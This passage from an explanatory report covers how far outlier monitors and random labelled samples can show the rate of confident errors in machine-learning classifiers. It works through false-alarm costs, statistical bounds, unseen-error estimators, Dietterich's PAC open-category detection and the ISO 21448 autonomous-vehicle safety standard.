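If alarms and errors are independent, the model is as likely to be wrong when no alarm sounds as it is overall. With the 12% catch rate from the earlier white-dog example, the error rate among inputs that raise no alarm is barely lower than the overall rate. To cut it to a tenth of the overall rate, the monitor would have to catch just over 90% of the errors. An operator can't learn whether a monitor does this from a published AUROC or FPR@95, because those figures usually measure how well a detector catches outliers rather than the model's errors.

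A monitor that raises no alarms for a while gives reason to suspect a fault. With the usual threshold, about 5% of ordinary inputs cause an alarm, so a working monitor has a 0.6% chance of staying silent through 100 independent inputs. The monitor may have crashed, or a camera may be sending the same picture over and over.

### The cost of checking alarms

When errors are rare, nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a system makes 100,000 confident predictions a day and ten are wrong. The monitor flags 1% of the correct predictions, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per alarm. The reviewer would spend more than eight hours a day on about 1,000 false alarms, to find at most ten errors.

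| Share of errors caught | Alarms a day | Errors found a day | Reviewing time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,009 | 9 | 56 minutes |
| 12% | 1,001 | 1.2 | 7 hours |

Either way, reviewing the alarms takes one person a little over eight hours a day, and more than 99% of them are false. A monitor that flagged 5% of the correct predictions would create about 42 hours of reviewing a day, more than five full-time jobs. Even with the better monitor, a reviewer sees about 110 false alarms for every real error and may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

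### What a random sample can bound

An operator can measure the error rate directly by labelling a random sample. If the true confident-error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random confident predictions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 randomly drawn confident predictions contain no errors, the error rate among confident predictions is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One error in the sample raises that bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

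A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 confident errors a day in a system that makes a million confident predictions daily. The bound is also a weak limit on error rates in small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the predictions contributes about 30 predictions to the sample, so its error rate could be as high as 9.5%. If white dogs make up 0.05% of the predictions and the model gets every one wrong, there is a 22% chance that the sample contains none.

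The bound holds only for the distribution the operator sampled. Suppose an animal shelter starts using the pet classifier, and the share of white dogs rises from 0.05% to 5%. The error rate is now at least 5%, even though the original sample was sound.

A targeted search gives no such bound, however many labels it uses, because the result depends on which inputs the testers choose. For example, 3,000 correctly classified outliers are evidence about outliers, but not about white dogs that the detector doesn't flag.

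An operator can sample some inputs more heavily than others and still get a fair estimate, as long as the choice within each group is random and the operator knows the group sizes. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 confident predictions raised an alarm. The operator labels 500 of those at random and finds 40 errors, then labels 2,000 of the other 95,000 at random and finds 30. The error rates are 8% with an alarm and 1.5% without one. Weighted by group size, the overall rate is

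0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1.5% = 1.8%

Dividing 70 errors by 2,500 labels would give 2.8%, which is too high. The same labels show that the monitor catches only about 22% of the errors, which is the number used in Bayes' rule.

### Estimating unseen kinds of error

A random sample can also suggest how many errors belong to kinds that nobody has found yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the best-known method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is

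P(next error is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of errors found and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Many one-off kinds suggest that there are more to come.

Suppose 4,000 random labels reveal 40 confident errors. Three common kinds account for 29 of them, two kinds occur twice each, and seven occur once. The chance that the next error is of a new kind is then about 7/40, or 17.5%. Since the overall error rate is about 1%, unseen kinds affect about 0.18% of predictions. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates a minimum for the number of unseen kinds:

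f₁² / (2 · f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. Here that is 49/4, or about 12, as many as the operator has already found.

Both estimates assume that the errors are independent random draws from the distribution that matters. They also depend on how someone sorts the errors into kinds. Splitting "white dogs" into breeds would create more kinds seen only once and raise both estimates without any change to the model. Neither formula identifies the unseen errors or measures how much harm they could do.

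Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count wild animals, works with two searches instead. If one team finds 30 kinds of error, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 kinds, or 40%, so its 20 kinds are probably about 40% of the total. That puts the total at about 50. The teams have found 38 different kinds between them, so about 12 are missing.

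This estimate works only if the searches are independent and every kind of error is about equally easy to find. Suppose both teams check only outliers, and there are another 150 kinds of error on ordinary-looking inputs. The estimate is still 50, but the true total is 200. Random sampling doesn't have this weakness, though it needs many labels to find rare kinds of error.

### Guaranteed detection of new categories

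An outlier monitor can come with a guarantee if it has extra information. The impossibility theorems described earlier apply to algorithms that learn only from ordinary data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) adds a second, unlabelled dataset that contains some novel inputs, from classes missing from the training data. The motivating example is co-author Dietterich's insect survey, where biologists have a clean collection of known species and each new stream sample mixes those species with unfamiliar ones.

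The method takes any outlier detector and works out where to put its threshold. Write α for the share of novel inputs in the mixed data. For a score s, let F₀(s), Fₘ(s) and Fₐ(s) be the shares of clean, mixed and novel inputs that score s or less. Then

Fₘ(s) = (1 − α) · F₀(s) + α · Fₐ(s)

and therefore

Fₐ(s) = (Fₘ(s) − (1 − α) · F₀(s)) / α

The operator can measure F₀ and Fₘ, so if α is known, the formula gives the share of novel inputs that a threshold at s would miss, without any labelled novel inputs. Suppose α is 10%, and 95% of the clean data and 87% of the mixed data score 5 or less. A threshold at 5 would then miss (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 15% of the novel inputs. To miss only 5%, the operator has to lower the threshold.

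This example also shows why the method needs an upper bound on α. An operator who underestimated α at 9% would calculate a missed share of 6% instead of 15%, set the threshold too high, and miss more novel inputs than planned. An operator who guessed 20% would calculate a missed share of 55% and set the threshold needlessly low, which would cause more false alarms but wouldn't push missed inputs above the planned level.

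The guarantee also allows for chance in the two samples. If the operator aims to miss a share q of the novel inputs, the monitor will catch at least 1 − q − ε of them, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as each dataset has more than

n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. With δ and ε both at 0.05, this is about 315,000 inputs when α is 10% and 35 million when α is 1%.

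In practice, much smaller datasets can be enough. In an experiment on artificial data with a target of 98%, the monitor caught 97.5% of the novel inputs on average when each dataset had 10,000 inputs and α was 10%. With 100 inputs per dataset and α at 1%, it caught 71%. The mixed dataset in that case contained about one novel input, which is very little data for setting a threshold.

A poor detector can still meet the guarantee, but only by raising many false alarms. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found false alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%. Overestimating α by up to one percentage point added between 1 and 34 percentage points to those rates.

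It is also hard to get a good upper bound on α. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) explains that the scores don't determine α in general and, under reasonable assumptions, give only a lower bound. In the example, α must be at least 8.4%, since otherwise Fₐ(5) would be negative, but it could be 30% if many novel inputs look ordinary.

An expert may know enough about the streams to set an upper limit on α, or the operator can get one by having someone inspect a random sample. If 3,000 random inputs contain nothing novel, α is below about 0.1%. But at that value the formula requires about 3.5 billion inputs in each dataset.

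The guarantee assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data, so it doesn't cover inputs an attacker picks to evade the monitor, or a species that reaches the stream next year. It also doesn't cover confident errors on known classes, such as errors on white dogs.

### Familiar features and near misses

Dietterich also compared AI systems with high-reliability organisations, whose staff assume that their systems have undiscovered faults and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms of those faults. For detecting anomalies and near misses, he gave AI systems a B and teams of people and AI a C. He gave both a D for explaining what they had detected.

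In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Dietterich gives a less favourable assessment than before, concluding that existing novelty detection methods perform poorly with deep learning. In one experiment, a network learned 80 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and the other 20 classes served as novel inputs. Isolation forest and LOF, applied to the network's features, had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, about the same as guessing. Using the largest logit as the novelty score did better, with an AUROC of 0.72 here and between 0.73 and 0.91 in other tests.

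Dietterich's explanation is that a network responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photograph of an unknown animal activates few of the features the network has learned, so its logits are small. An elephant with wings would still activate the elephant features, and the network would ignore the wings. If this is right, when a logit-based monitor raises no alarm, it mainly means that the network found enough familiar features in the input, which could still contain something new.

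He expects large models trained on varied data to help, because they can represent many more things. That seems reasonable, but large models still missed most of the mistaken ImageNet photographs described earlier.

A clean safety record can mislead in a similar way. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's software records no problem because the distance never fell below two metres, but it would have if the pedestrian hadn't moved. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss. To detect it, the software would have to estimate what the pedestrian would otherwise have done, which he lists as a subject for future research.

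### Safety standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle has broken, such as a failure to recognise an object on the road. According to its introduction, several causes of such hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning.

The standard replaced a preliminary version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). That version sorts driving scenarios into four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Developers should shrink the unknown unsafe area as much as they can with an acceptable level of effort. Each hazardous scenario they discover moves into the known unsafe area, where they can work on it. The 2022 standard kept a chapter on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous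 scenarios and added one on activities after customers start using the system.

The 2019 version also tells designers to consider wrong outputs that a component reports with high confidence, because a system may be built to ignore low-confidence outputs. These high-confidence errors are unknown unknowns in the sense used here.

ISO lists twelve methods for evaluating the remaining risk in real use, including long road tests, fleet tests, random inputs and comparison with existing systems. Outlier monitoring isn't one of them. The closest item, recognising when a car has left the conditions it was designed for, is in a separate list of design improvements. It makes sense there because a monitor can reduce risk, but the absence of alarms doesn't show how much risk remains.

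For test driving, the 2019 version gives a rule much like the one for 3,000 labelled predictions. To show with confidence C that incidents occur at a rate of at most r per kilometre, a car has to drive without an incident for

distance = −ln(1 − C) / r

The text has "greater than or equal to" where it must mean "at most". For a target of one incident per million kilometres and 95% confidence, the distance is 3 million kilometres. Before testing starts, developers have to define what counts as unintended behaviour and what resets the distance to zero. They also have to explain why the test conditions represent real use. One example plan has 35% of the driving at night and 5% in snow.

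False alarms can be dangerous in a car because an emergency brake acts on them, and the car behind may not stop in time. ISO shows how to derive an acceptable rate from accident statistics. Suppose 10 million cars each drive 12,000 kilometres a year and together have 60,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. If a simulation shows that one in ten false brakings causes a collision, the limit is one false braking per 200,000 kilometres.

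At this limit, false braking would cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen, so the system would have to prevent at least as many other collisions to avoid making things worse. A test of 200,000 kilometres would be weak evidence, because a system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of passing it. ISO includes an extra factor that developers can use to lengthen the test. Tripling the distance would cut that chance to about 5%, giving 95% confidence that a system that passes is within the limit.

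Regulators also distinguish between representative and targeted evidence. The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM, 2023) describes one approach that weights scenarios by how often they occur and another that analyses specific scenarios. It treats them as complementary, for much the same reason that an operator needs both a random sample and a targeted search.

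The rules are still changing. A new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was a working draft in July 2026. In June, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the rules are built around a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Manufacturers also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find.

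A manufacturer could include an outlier monitor in a safety case, but would need to show what share of the system's errors it catches. In-service reports alone won't show this, because they leave out confident errors that neither trigger the monitor nor lead to a crash or complaint. Those errors will be found only if someone also labels a random sample of the drives that seemed to go well.
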